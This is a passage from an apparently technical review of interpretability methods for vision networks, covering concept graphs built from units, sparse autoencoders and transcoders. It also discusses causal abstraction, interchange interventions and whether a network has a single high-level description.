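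In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers to judge whether two objects are the same. They often found an early stage that stores each object's features, followed by a stage that compares them. This human-interpretable account was recovered from the networks, but the task has only two possible answers. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) applied interchange training and distributed alignment search to CLIP with real images and texts. Its high-level model requires an image's description to score higher than its caption. Here, training installed the abstraction, which covers a preference between texts but does not explain how CLIP recognises anything in the picture.

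The recent experiments that come closest to a real test involve vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the state at the last position of one prompt (the base) with the state from another (the source), one layer at a time. The models kept their original answer after swaps in early layers and gave the source's answer after swaps in the last layers. After swaps in the middle layers, they gave the base object at the same *ordinal position* as the source's answer, so if the source's answer was its second object, the model named the second object in the base. The same three phases appeared in every model and every image set. This is quite strong evidence for an intermediate variable, because a hypothesis about position predicts the middle-layer answer, which is neither the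 original answer nor the source's.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made similar swaps for 197 image pairs and measured the effect on the model's scores for the counts 1 to 9. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that represents whether a noun is singular or plural. Position, count and grammatical number all have values that people already agree on.

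## Turning graphs of units into graphs of concepts

Methods that build upwards from the network do not need a high-level model in advance. They start from a graph whose nodes are units, features or whole blocks and whose edges are weights or measured effects, like the circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found in vision transformers. Turning such a graph into one that people can read is called *lifting*, and it takes four operations:

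1. *Grouping*: decide which units or directions form one node.
2. *Naming*: give each node a label, such as "wheel".
3. *Combining edges*: replace all the connections between two groups with one edge, and give it a strength.
4. *Stating the function*: specify how each node's value follows from the values of the nodes that feed it, for example "on if wheels and windows are both present".

A graph with named nodes and arrows of different thickness is incomplete until someone states the function that computes each concept from its inputs. Arrows from "wheels" and "windows" to "car", for example, don't show whether the network needs both or whether either would do. An experimenter can't test the graph with interchange interventions without these functions, because they are needed to predict what value "car" should take after a swap.

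### When an edge has no single strength

Combining edges can fail even when every label is right. Suppose that two units both respond to wheels. Unit *a* prefers car wheels and unit *b* prefers bicycle wheels, and a researcher groups them into one node called "wheel". Both feed a car unit, *a* with a weight of +0.9 and *b* with a weight of −0.4. An experimenter who now sets "wheel" to present has three ways to do it:

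| Units switched on | Change in the car unit's input |
|---|---|
| *a* | +0.9 |
| *b* | −0.4 |
| *a* and *b* | +0.5 |

So the edge from "wheel" to "car" has no single strength, or even a single sign. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call this an *ambiguous manipulation*. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, one of which raises the risk of heart disease while the other lowers it. The effect of raising total cholesterol by a given amount depends on which kind went up.

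The average effect depends on the images used, even when the network's weights stay the same. If 70% of the wheel photographs in a collection activate only *a*, 20% only *b* and 10% both, the average effect is 0.63 − 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.6. In a collection of cycling photographs where 20% activate only *a*, 70% only *b* and 10% both, it is 0.18 − 0.28 + 0.05 = −0.05.

A researcher could also define the node's value as 0.9*a* − 0.4*b*, which makes the edge to the car unit exactly 1. This only works for one child, because a bus unit with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 would need a different combination, and people wouldn't call either combination "wheel". The remaining option is to split the node into "car wheel" and "bicycle wheel", which is accurate but makes the graph larger.

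Removing a concept is less ambiguous than adding one, because there is only one way for both units to be off. The effect still depends on which units were on before.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) avoids the problem by not grouping units, so each connection keeps its own strength. Each node is a single unit, and a concept corresponds to a whole circuit of them. But the method found 20 such circuits for one image in a ResNet50, and the nodes are still units rather than concepts.

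### A causal model over compressed activations

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) made an attempt in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that covers all four operations, at least in outline. They argued that a causal model of individual neurons would be technically correct but useless as an explanation, since a person wants to ask about heads and not about neuron 212, and they built a model with concepts as its variables.

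1. Insert autoencoders at several depths of a trained convolutional network. Each one compresses a layer's activations into a small number of maps and rebuilds the activations from them.
2. Train each autoencoder with three losses. One penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt activations, another (with a much larger weight) penalises changes in the network's output probabilities, and the last rewards maps that are sparse and smooth.
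3. Run many images through the network. Each time, set every map to zero with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, and record the values of all the maps.
4. Average each map to one number and sort the numbers into two bins, low and high.
5. Fit a Bayesian network, which is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The parents are the variables one layer earlier.

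They changed the maps instead of the activations because changing activations directly could produce a combination that no image would cause. The decoder should turn an edited map back into more realistic activations.

The fitted model gives the effect of setting a variable to a value x as P(output | do(x)) − P(output), where "do" marks an intervention. Harradon and colleagues average this effect over the variable's values. In a VGG-16 trained to detect pedestrians, the largest average effect of any variable was 0.175. The average was 0.097 for a map that seems to outline a person and 0.0007 for one that seems to respond to feet. These descriptions come from a person looking at the images with the most similar maps, and they were not tested experimentally.

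The probability tables describe how concepts combine, and they are short enough to read because few maps remained active after training. Harradon and colleagues list 14 variables for this network, four of them in the deepest layer, so a table for the output needs only 2⁴ = 16 rows. The averaging and binning that keep the tables short also discard a lot of information. A map's average doesn't show where the feature is, so the model cannot represent that a head is above a body. The label "high" is ambiguous in the same way as "wheel", because it covers many different maps that may affect later layers differently.

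Harradon and colleagues say that the concept model should respond to changes in the input as the neuron-level model does, which is close to what causal abstraction requires. But they don't report how often it does. The effects come from the fitted tables, so they are only as accurate as the fit.

### Concepts from segments of images

The *Visual Concept Connectome* (VCC; Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) covers more layers and more kinds of network, but contains no functions. It is named after the connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain, and consists of a separate graph for each class.

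1. Run 50 images of the class through the network. In the deepest chosen layer, divide each image into segments of similar activation. Divide each segment again using the layer before, and continue down to the earliest layer.
2. Black out everything outside a segment, put the segment through the network alone and average its activations over positions.
3. In each layer, cluster these averages with k-means and discard the clusters with too few images. The centre of each remaining cluster is a node.
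4. For an earlier concept, train a linear classifier to separate its segments from random images. As in TCAV, this gives a concept direction v.
5. For each segment x of a later concept with centre q, check whether a small step along v in the earlier layer brings the later layer's activation f(x) closer to q. The strength of the edge is the share of segments for which it does.

(The formula in the paper counts positive derivatives of the distance ‖f(x) − q‖, which would mean moving away from q, but the text describes the opposite.)

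The concept direction resolves the ambiguity of "wheel" implicitly. Suppose the later node is the car unit and the wheel segments activate *a* and *b* equally, so that v points along (1, 1). A step along v changes the car unit's input in proportion to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the edge gets the maximum strength of 1. If most of the segments instead show bicycles and v points along (0.2, 1), the change is proportional to 0.18 − 0.4 = −0.22, and the edge gets a strength of 0.

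In a graph of all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 for the class "tow truck", one node in the ninth layer shows wheels on a road, and its inputs include a node for wheels and a node for asphalt. The method partly builds in this relation between part and whole, because it looks for earlier segments inside later ones, and a segment inside "wheel on the road" will almost always be a piece of wheel or road. The segmentation doesn't determine the strength of the edges, so that strength is separate evidence of whether the network assembles the scene from its parts.

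Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes by subtracting a growing multiple of a randomly chosen concept from each of four layers. Across 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. General damage therefore can't explain the whole drop, which shows that the clusters matter to the network.

The test of the edges is weaker. For each concept, they averaged the edge strengths on all paths from the concept to the class, and compared this average with the total class score that the concept's segments produced on their own. The two were positively correlated in every network they report. But a segment that shows most of a tow truck should score high on both measures even if many individual edges are wrong. They did not remove one concept, such as "wheels", and measure the effect on another, such as "wheel on the road".

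The graphs have a similar shape in different networks. The number of concepts for a class peaks at around 20, about a third of the way through the network, and falls to about two in the last layer, usually one for the object and one for the background. Kowal and colleagues think this reflects the structure of ImageNet's photographs. It may also reflect their use of the silhouette method to choose the number of segments, since that method can't return fewer than two. They acknowledge that another method could give different graphs.

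They also used the graphs to examine mistakes. A ResNet50 had classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, so they compared segments of the image with the concepts of both classes. The wheels and handlebars matched "tricycle", while a folding hood and the background matched "rickshaw". This explanation of the error is plausible, but they did not test it by editing the hood out of the picture or its concept out of the activations.

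### Tracing concepts through one image

A connectome describes a class on average, whereas the *Interlayer Concept Graph* in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) traces a single image. It uses a dictionary of concept directions for each layer, shared by all classes. To build each dictionary, Kim and colleagues sample one activation vector from each of 50,000 images, favouring positions that contribute to the network's output. They then cluster the vectors into eight times as many groups as the layer has units and take the centre of each group as a concept direction.

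To find which concepts are present at a position p, they approximate its activation x_p as a weighted sum of concept directions. They choose the weights u, which they call coefficients, to minimise

½‖x_p − Vu‖² + λ‖u‖₁,

where the columns of V are the concept directions. The second term keeps most of the coefficients at zero. People name a concept after looking at examples, but each example comes with a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the vector. This helps in deep layers, where a vector at one position may depend on pixels elsewhere in the image.

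For an edge from an earlier concept to a later one, they rebuild the earlier layer's activations from its concept coefficients, run the network up to the later layer, and measure how closely the activations there align with the later concept's direction. They then use Integrated Gradients to divide this score among the earlier concepts. This method scales all the coefficients together from zero to their actual values, averages the score's derivative with respect to each coefficient along the way, and multiplies that average by the coefficient's actual value.

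Kim and colleagues tested the edges in a ResNet50 by deleting earlier concepts in order of edge strength and tracking the alignment with the later concept over 100 images. They also started with no concepts and inserted the strongest first. Of the methods they compared for computing edge strength, Integrated Gradients made the alignment fall most steeply during deletion and rise fastest during insertion. This tests whether one concept affects another much more directly than the connectome test did, since it changes one concept and measures the other. With only some of the concepts inserted, the alignment sometimes exceeded its normal level, and it returned to normal once the concepts with negative edges were back. So the graph also captures some suppression, as with stripes in the toy car unit.

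However, the test uses the rebuilt activations, which differ considerably from the real ones. Across eight layers, the length of the error was 37% to 69% of the original activation's length, so an edge that is correct for the rebuilt layer can still be wrong for the network. Kim and colleagues chose clustering because its error was usually lower than that of sparse autoencoders. But in six of the eight layers their autoencoders had an error above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere, so the comparison is weak evidence about well-trained autoencoders.

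In one example, the ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph has a route from the lower half of the image through striped legs and a striped face to "tiger cat", and another from the upper half to "boxer". Kim and colleagues conclude that the two routes competed and the incorrect "boxer" route prevailed. The graph's edges are consistent with this explanation, but they present the case as a qualitative illustration and did not remove the boxer concepts to test whether the classification changed.

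### Removing a named concept

In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure graph edges by ablation and automate the naming of features. Their toolbox for vision transformers, ViSAE, starts with a set of images and a list of concepts covering four levels: colours and edges, textures and shapes, objects and parts, and scenes and actions. These levels follow a rough division of labour between areas of the human visual system. According to the abstract, they prepare this set because researchers otherwise have little control over the concepts that sparse autoencoders cover, and because interpreting features by hand is subjective and hard to scale.

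A look-up in CLIP's embedding space assigns each sparse autoencoder feature a name from the list. The following steps produce the edges, with the concept "lights" in one layer as an example.

1. Encode the layer's activations into features.
2. Set the "lights" feature to zero and decode the rest back into activations.
3. Run the next transformer block on the result and encode its output.
4. Record how far each feature in that layer has dropped. The drop is the strength of the edge from "lights" to that feature.

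For a picture of a school bus, the resulting graph begins with colours such as "yellow" and "green". It continues with "grid" and "round", then "vehicle", "lights", "sign" and "trees", and ends with "bus", "stop sign", "flashing lights" and "school". Each edge measures what the network would lose on this image without the concept. It also includes the effect of the attention heads, because the experimenter reruns the whole block. Decoding alone changes the activations a little, so the experimenter should measure the drop against a reconstruction with nothing removed.

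Like CLIP-Dissect, the look-up returns a name even if no entry on the list fits, and a graph that runs from colours to objects looks convincing even when some labels are wrong. Editing the features partly tests the labels. A CLIP network was 54% confident that a photograph of a waterbird in front of trees and rocks showed a landbird. Setting the "tree" and "rock" features to zero made the network classify it as a waterbird with 89% confidence. Roughly doubling both features instead raised its confidence in "landbird" to 94%. Both edits changed the result in the expected direction, which supports the names, although this is only one image.

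### Cross-layer transcoders

All these methods measure edges by running images through the network. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to read the edges between concepts from the weights, as Olah's group did for units. They use a *transcoder*, a small network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input. A transcoder's features therefore describe steps of a computation as well as the contents of a layer.

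In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a design from research on language models, a feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. Let x_l be the input of the MLP block in layer l. The transcoder computes a list of feature strengths,

z_l = φ(E_l x_l),

where E_l is the encoder for layer l and φ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. It then predicts the block's output as

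ŷ_l = D_{1→l} z_1 + D_{2→l} z_2 + … + D_{l→l} z_l,

where the decoder D_{k→l} holds the vectors that the features of layer k write to layer l. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise the sum of ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. Chen and colleagues trained transcoders on ImageNet for CLIP, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and a supervised vision transformer. Each layer has 6,144 features, a size they chose as a compromise between accuracy and interpretability.

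#### Edges from weights

A feature s affects a later feature t through the residual stream. It writes a vector in each layer between them, and t reads from the stream with its own encoder vector. The strength of the connection is the dot product

w(s→t) = (sum of the vectors s writes between the two layers) · (the vector t reads with).

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a wheel feature writes (0.6, 0.1) in one layer and (0.3, −0.1) in the next. The sum is (0.9, 0). If a car feature reads with (1, 0.5), the weight is 0.9, so a wheel feature of strength 1 adds 0.9 to the car feature's input.

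These weights can mislead because of interference. Two features that never occur in the same image may still have a large dot product. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active together:

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) · w(s→t).

If "wheel" has a weight of 0.9 to "car" and the two are active together in 4% of cases, their edge becomes 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. A feature for coral reefs might have a weight of 1.2 to "car" but be active with it in only 0.01% of cases, which gives an edge of 0.0001 × 1.2 = 0.00012.

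The correction has two drawbacks. First, it makes the edges depend on the images used to count co-activations, whereas the raw weights are the same for every image, which Chen and colleagues present as the main advantage of their graph. Second, it hides suppression, because stronger suppression can make an edge weaker. In the toy car unit, max(0, 0.9w + 0.7g − 0.8s − 0.5), stripes and the car unit are active together in one of the eight on-or-off cases, so the stripe edge is −0.8/8 = −0.1. Wheels and the car unit are active together in three cases, so the wheel edge is 0.9 × 3/8 = 0.34. If the stripe weight were −1.2, stripes and the car unit would never be active together, and the stripe edge would be 0.

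#### The school-bus graph

A transformer with 12 layers of 6,144 features has about 2.5 billion pairs of features in different layers. Chen and colleagues call the full graph "too complex for humans to interpret", so they extract smaller ones. To get a graph for a class, they start with the last-layer features that the class's images activate most, add the few earlier features with the strongest edges to them, and repeat until they find no more.

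For a single image they use a different edge, the measure of contribution with which Dreyer and colleagues split polysemantic units,

A(s→t) = a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s,

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the two features. They add up the contributions over all patches, keep the features that contribute most to the class score, and then keep the strongest edges between those.

For a photograph of a school bus, the graph for CLIP runs from colours and textures, including "blue" and "grid", through "wheels" and "windows" to "working vehicle" and "school bus". This is close to the conceptual description a person would hope for, and it came from the network without anyone proposing it beforehand. However, a person named the nodes from the images that activate them most, so each label reflects only the feature's strongest activations. Summing over patches also removes the spatial layout. The car detector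 interpreted by hand in InceptionV1 had windows above and wheels below, but this graph would be the same if the wheels were above the windows, as long as the features had the same strengths and effects.

#### Removing the top ten concepts

Chen and colleagues tested the graph of corrected weights on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the ten earlier concepts with the strongest edges, replaced each concept's value with its average, and measured accuracy on the class. They repeated this with ten random concepts, and with the ten ranked highest by each half of the formula alone.

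| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| ten random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| top ten by corrected weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In CLIP, removing ten concepts out of tens of thousands lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points, while removing random ones raises it by six, for unclear reasons. The random control is probably too easy. Only about 35 of a layer's 6,144 features are active at a time, so ten features drawn from the whole dictionary would usually all be inactive on a given patch. The comparison with the two halves of the formula is more convincing. Removing concepts that often appear with the class lowers accuracy by 10 points, and removing concepts with large weights lowers it by 12, so neither frequency nor weight alone explains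 the loss of 38. The pattern in DINO is the same but much weaker.

This is good evidence that the graph picks out concepts that matter, but only indirect evidence about its edges. If the graph had an edge from "wheels" to "working vehicle" but the network used wheels through some other feature, removing "wheels" would lower accuracy just as much. To test the edge, an experimenter would have to remove "wheels" and measure the effect on "working vehicle", as Kim and colleagues did with their concepts. The accuracy test also doesn't check the nodes' names, since the results would be the same whatever the nodes were called.

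Chen and colleagues measured the faithfulness of single-image graphs by how much of the class score remains when only the graph's features are kept. Transcoders were more faithful than sparse autoencoders of the same size and sparsity on all three networks, by an average of 24.4% on CLIP.

#### Shortcuts and backgrounds

Chen and colleagues also used the graph to look for *spurious correlations*, which are cues that a network relies on although they don't belong to the class. They searched for concepts with a large weight to a class but few co-activations with it, and found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Earlier research had found the same two shortcuts, which supports the method. But the correction treats the same pattern as interference and suppresses it. Although they counted co-activations on a different set of images for this search, the weights and counts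 alone can't show whether a concept is a shortcut or an accident of overlapping directions. Removing the concept and measuring the change in the class score could show which it is.

Another experiment used the dataset that the waterbird example comes from, where most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The researchers built one graph from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds fell from 98% to 95%. For the same waterbirds, accuracy reached 53% when the procedure used a sparse autoencoder, and 60% with a method that removes land-related concepts chosen by hand. Removing the same number of concepts at random from among the most active lowered it to 22%. So the graphs locate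 the background's influence. However, the procedure doesn't use the concepts' names, so it would work even if nobody could interpret the graphs.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders mainly capture the MLP blocks and reflect attention only indirectly. If the network recognises a bus from windows in one patch and wheels in another, an attention head has to combine the two, and the edges read from the weights omit that step.

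### The rule that combines concepts

These five methods have recovered the nodes and edge strengths of concept graphs in many networks, but they have rarely recovered the operation that combines the concepts. In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment could have shown the proposed operation to be wrong.

| Method | Grouping | Naming | Edges | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | done | by eye | done | done |
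| Visual Concept Connectome | tested | by eye | tested in bulk | none |
| Interlayer Concept Graph | done | by eye | tested | none |
| ViSAE | done | automatic, partly tested | done | none |
| cross-layer transcoders | tested | by eye | tested indirectly | none |

Edge strengths can't replace the function. Take again the car unit without stripes, max(0, 0.9w + 0.7g − c), which is an "and" with c = 0.9 and an "or" with c = 0.1. For an image that contains both, simplified versions of the methods would give these strengths for the edges from wheels and windows:

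| Edge strength | "and" unit (c = 0.9) | "or" unit (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| raw weight | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| share of positive derivatives | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 and 0.31 | 0.84 and 0.66 |
| drop after removal | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 |

The two units have identical raw weights and identical shares of positive derivatives. Integrated Gradients gives smaller numbers for the "and" unit, but an "or" unit with smaller weights could produce the same numbers. The drop in a unit's output when a concept is removed is informative only together with the output that remains. Removing either concept from the "and" unit leaves 0, while the "or" unit still outputs 0.6 without wheels and 0.8 without windows.

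Some rules cannot be represented by any set of edge strengths. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, give the example of a diagnosis that requires symptoms A and B together or C and D together, but does not follow from mixed pairs such as A and C. Suppose each symptom added a fixed amount (a, b, c or d) and the diagnosis followed when the sum exceeded a threshold θ. The valid pairs require a + b > θ and c + d > θ, so the four amounts must sum to more than 2θ. But the mixed pairs require a + c ≤ θ and b + d ≤ θ, so the sum must also be at most 2θ, which is a contradiction.

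Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili arrange concepts in a decision tree instead, which can express such rules. They also define when a concept is necessary for a class (every image the network assigns to the class contains it) or sufficient (the network assigns every image that contains it to the class). These statements are easy to read, but the method starts from concepts that people have labelled, so it doesn't turn a graph of units into a graph of concepts. The definitions also only compare sets of images, so if every photograph that a network classifies as a bus contains a road, "road" counts as necessary even if the network doesn't use it.

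To recover a rule from the mechanism, an experimenter has to remove different combinations of concepts and record how the later concept changes. If 35 features are active in a layer, there are 595 pairs to remove, and far more groups of three. Kim and colleagues remove several concepts at once, but always in order of strength, which covers few of the combinations. Only Harradon and colleagues, whose method is the oldest of the five, collect such data systematically. They zero each map independently one time in ten, so any given pair of maps is missing together in about 1% of their runs.

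## Whether there is only one high-level description

Even if an experimenter removed every combination of concepts and recorded every result, more than one rule might fit the record. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data can determine a single setting of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if, by a fixed standard, it fits the evidence and no incompatible explanation does.

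Different explanations can be compatible. "This unit detects buses" and "this unit detects vehicles with lettering" can both be true, because the second only adds detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if both cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

A search for a high-level description can therefore end with any of the following:

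- *several circuits for one behaviour*, when different subsets of the network's parts each reproduce it;
- *several descriptions for one circuit*, when different algorithms fit the same parts;
- *several alignments for one description*, when a variable such as "wheel" could correspond to either of two groups of units.

Żukowska and colleagues repeatedly searched for a circuit for one class and found different sets of edges. The nodes can also differ when sparse autoencoders are trained with different seeds.

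Several circuits can share one high-level description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups circuits that share an interpretation into one "implementation", and groups alignments in a similar way. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions also doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. Knowing which of two places holds "wheel" matters for editing that variable, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the network recognises a bus.

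### Two ways to recognise a profile

A face in profile shows exactly one eye. Suppose that a small network receives two inputs, A for a visible left eye and B for a visible right eye, and has to answer "profile" when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called *exclusive-or*. Here are two ways to compute it:

- from "A or B" and "A and B": at least one eye is visible, but not both;
- from "A without B" and "B without A": only the left eye is visible, or only the right.

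| Input (A, B) | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both descriptions give the right answer for every input, so comparing their answers on photographs can't distinguish them. But a layer that holds only "A or B" and "A and B" has the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it doesn't record which eye is visible. A layer that holds only "A without B" and "B without A" has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it doesn't distinguish the back of a head from a full face.

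A layer's activations can rule out a description. If they are identical for (A, B) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), they cannot determine "A without B", so the description that uses this variable is false of that layer. Likewise, identical activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1) rule out the description that uses "A and B". An earlier layer might still contain the missing variable.

Suppose that a layer simply holds A and B. Each of the four inputs produces different activations, and all four intermediate variables can be computed from those activations, so the layer's contents are consistent with both descriptions. As Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a network need not use information that someone can decode from it.

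To choose between the descriptions, an experimenter has to find out what the rest of the network does with A and B. Suppose the next layer computes

left = max(0, A − B)

right = max(0, B − A),

and the network answers "profile" if left + right is above 0.5. This layer implements "A without B" and "B without A". The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, with its separate pathways for heads facing left and right, has a similar structure.

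### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that the researchers could check almost every possible explanation. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each, and the researchers searched it in two ways.

1. *Circuits first.* Try every subset of the network's parts and keep those that give the right answer on every test input. Then label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "and", by finding a threshold that divides its activations into 0s and 1s in a way that fits the labels of its inputs.
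2. *Descriptions first.* Take a candidate algorithm, try every assignment of its variables to groups of units, and keep those that pass every interchange intervention.

The circuits-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The descriptions-first search tested only two algorithms and found perfect alignments for both, 159 altogether, excluding any contained in a broader alignment.

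When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuits-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the descriptions-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuits-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment in the descriptions-first search.

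However, the totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit from another exclusive-or network. The same first-layer unit is labelled "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with one of 0.321. The unit must have at least three levels of activation, and each label ignores one of the differences between them. The labels conflict because they reduce a graded unit to two values, and a description with three values would remove the conflict.

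Two other labellings differ only at the output, which is fed by two units, P and Q. One labelling describes the output as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P". These descriptions disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces under the given labels. An experimenter could set both units to 0 and see which description is right, but the circuits-first search doesn't intervene on units in this way. Some of the circuits may not be real alternatives either, because adding a part that has no effect leaves a perfect circuit perfect.

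Interventions left far fewer candidates than the 114,230 labellings that the circuits-first search found for the same network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and only four aligned perfectly with the network, so the high-level description was still not unique.

Training a network on several logic functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A classifier with 1,000 classes might therefore have fewer explanations than these networks. But it also has far more units, and in the experiments, networks with more units had more explanations. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

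Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They enumerated circuits only in the small part at the end and found 3,209 that worked. Each forms a working circuit for the full network when combined with everything before it, so the full network has at least that many. This is evidence that several circuits can produce the same behaviour in a network trained on images. They didn't look for rival descriptions of those circuits, and none of the units stood for a named concept.

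### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search lets a researcher rotate a layer's activations before looking for a variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues consider what happens if the researcher may apply any reversible function instead. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network on every interchange intervention, provided that five premises hold:

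1. The inputs are countable. This is true of digital images of a given size, which have a fixed number of pixels with a limited number of possible values.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to have a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
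5. The network solves the task.

The profile network shows how the proof works. Suppose someone wants to show that the layer holding A and B contains "A or B" and "A and B". They map the two activations to two new coordinates, each of which encodes the whole input as N for no eyes, L for the left eye only, R for the right eye only or F for a full face. Any four different numbers can serve as these codes. The left eye alone becomes LL, and a full face becomes FF. They then read "A or B" from the first coordinate and "A and B" from the second.

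With LL as the base and FF as the source, swapping the second coordinate gives LF, which no image produces. In this state "A or B" and "A and B" are both 1, so the network should not output "profile". The rest of the network runs on activations, so the map has to translate LF back into them, and it can assign LF to any point that no image occupies. The point (0.3, 0.3) works, since left and right are then both 0.

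Someone who prefers the other description would read "A without B" from the first coordinate and "B without A" from the second. In the state LF, these are 1 and 0, so under this description the network should answer "profile". This person's map can translate LF into (0.9, 0.1), which makes left equal to 0.8. There are 12 mixed states like LF, and by choosing a suitable point for each, both people can pass every test on the same network with different maps.

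In the exclusive-or example, a description could be excluded because different inputs produced the same activations in a layer. Under the second premise, this never happens, so a layer's activations can't exclude any description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the premise almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that ReLUs and narrow layers can break it, as happens in the second layer of the profile network.

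The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. To test this, the researchers trained maps of different complexity. On the pair-matching task from the earlier work on distributed alignment search, linear maps again did worse in later layers. Complex nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer and also reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

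The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task that requires identifying which of two people received something. Nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The fifth premise is therefore not always necessary in practice. But one algorithm for the pair-matching task, which keeps a copy of the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their nonlinear map was too small for it. An actual search for a map can therefore fail, even though the claim about "any algorithm" holds in principle.

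### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This gives the right result in the profile network. For the layer that holds A and B, no linear map with one coordinate per variable passes all the swaps for either description, and none should, because the layer holds the two inputs themselves and the network combines them only in the next layer.

Linear maps also gave more sensible results for the largest Pythia model tested. Their accuracy rose over training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex nonlinear maps were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to see this as evidence that the model stores its variables as directions, but they say that they cannot justify it formally. They also cite research in which language models represent the days of the week around a circle. If a network represents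 a variable nonlinearly, researchers who use only linear maps could reject a true description.

Linear maps can also make false high-level descriptions appear correct. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

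Suppose the extra unit is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both phrases are singular, so their states are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). An experimenter takes "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, and swaps the coordinate along the diagonal between the two axes. The swap adds 3 to both of the base's numbers and gives (0, 2), so the model produces a plural verb. The model does not use gender to choose between "is" and "are"; it only appears to because the experimenter's map combines the two axes.

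Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. An image network could have the same problem if, for example, one direction recorded snow without affecting the bus score and another raised the bus score.

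Running the model normally would expose the error about gender, since the model doesn't follow "the woman" with "are". This check doesn't help with a false description that gives the right outputs, like the wrong account of the profile network. To rule out such a description, researchers need evidence that the two directions are connected when the network runs normally and that swaps have the predicted effect.

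### New inputs and simpler descriptions

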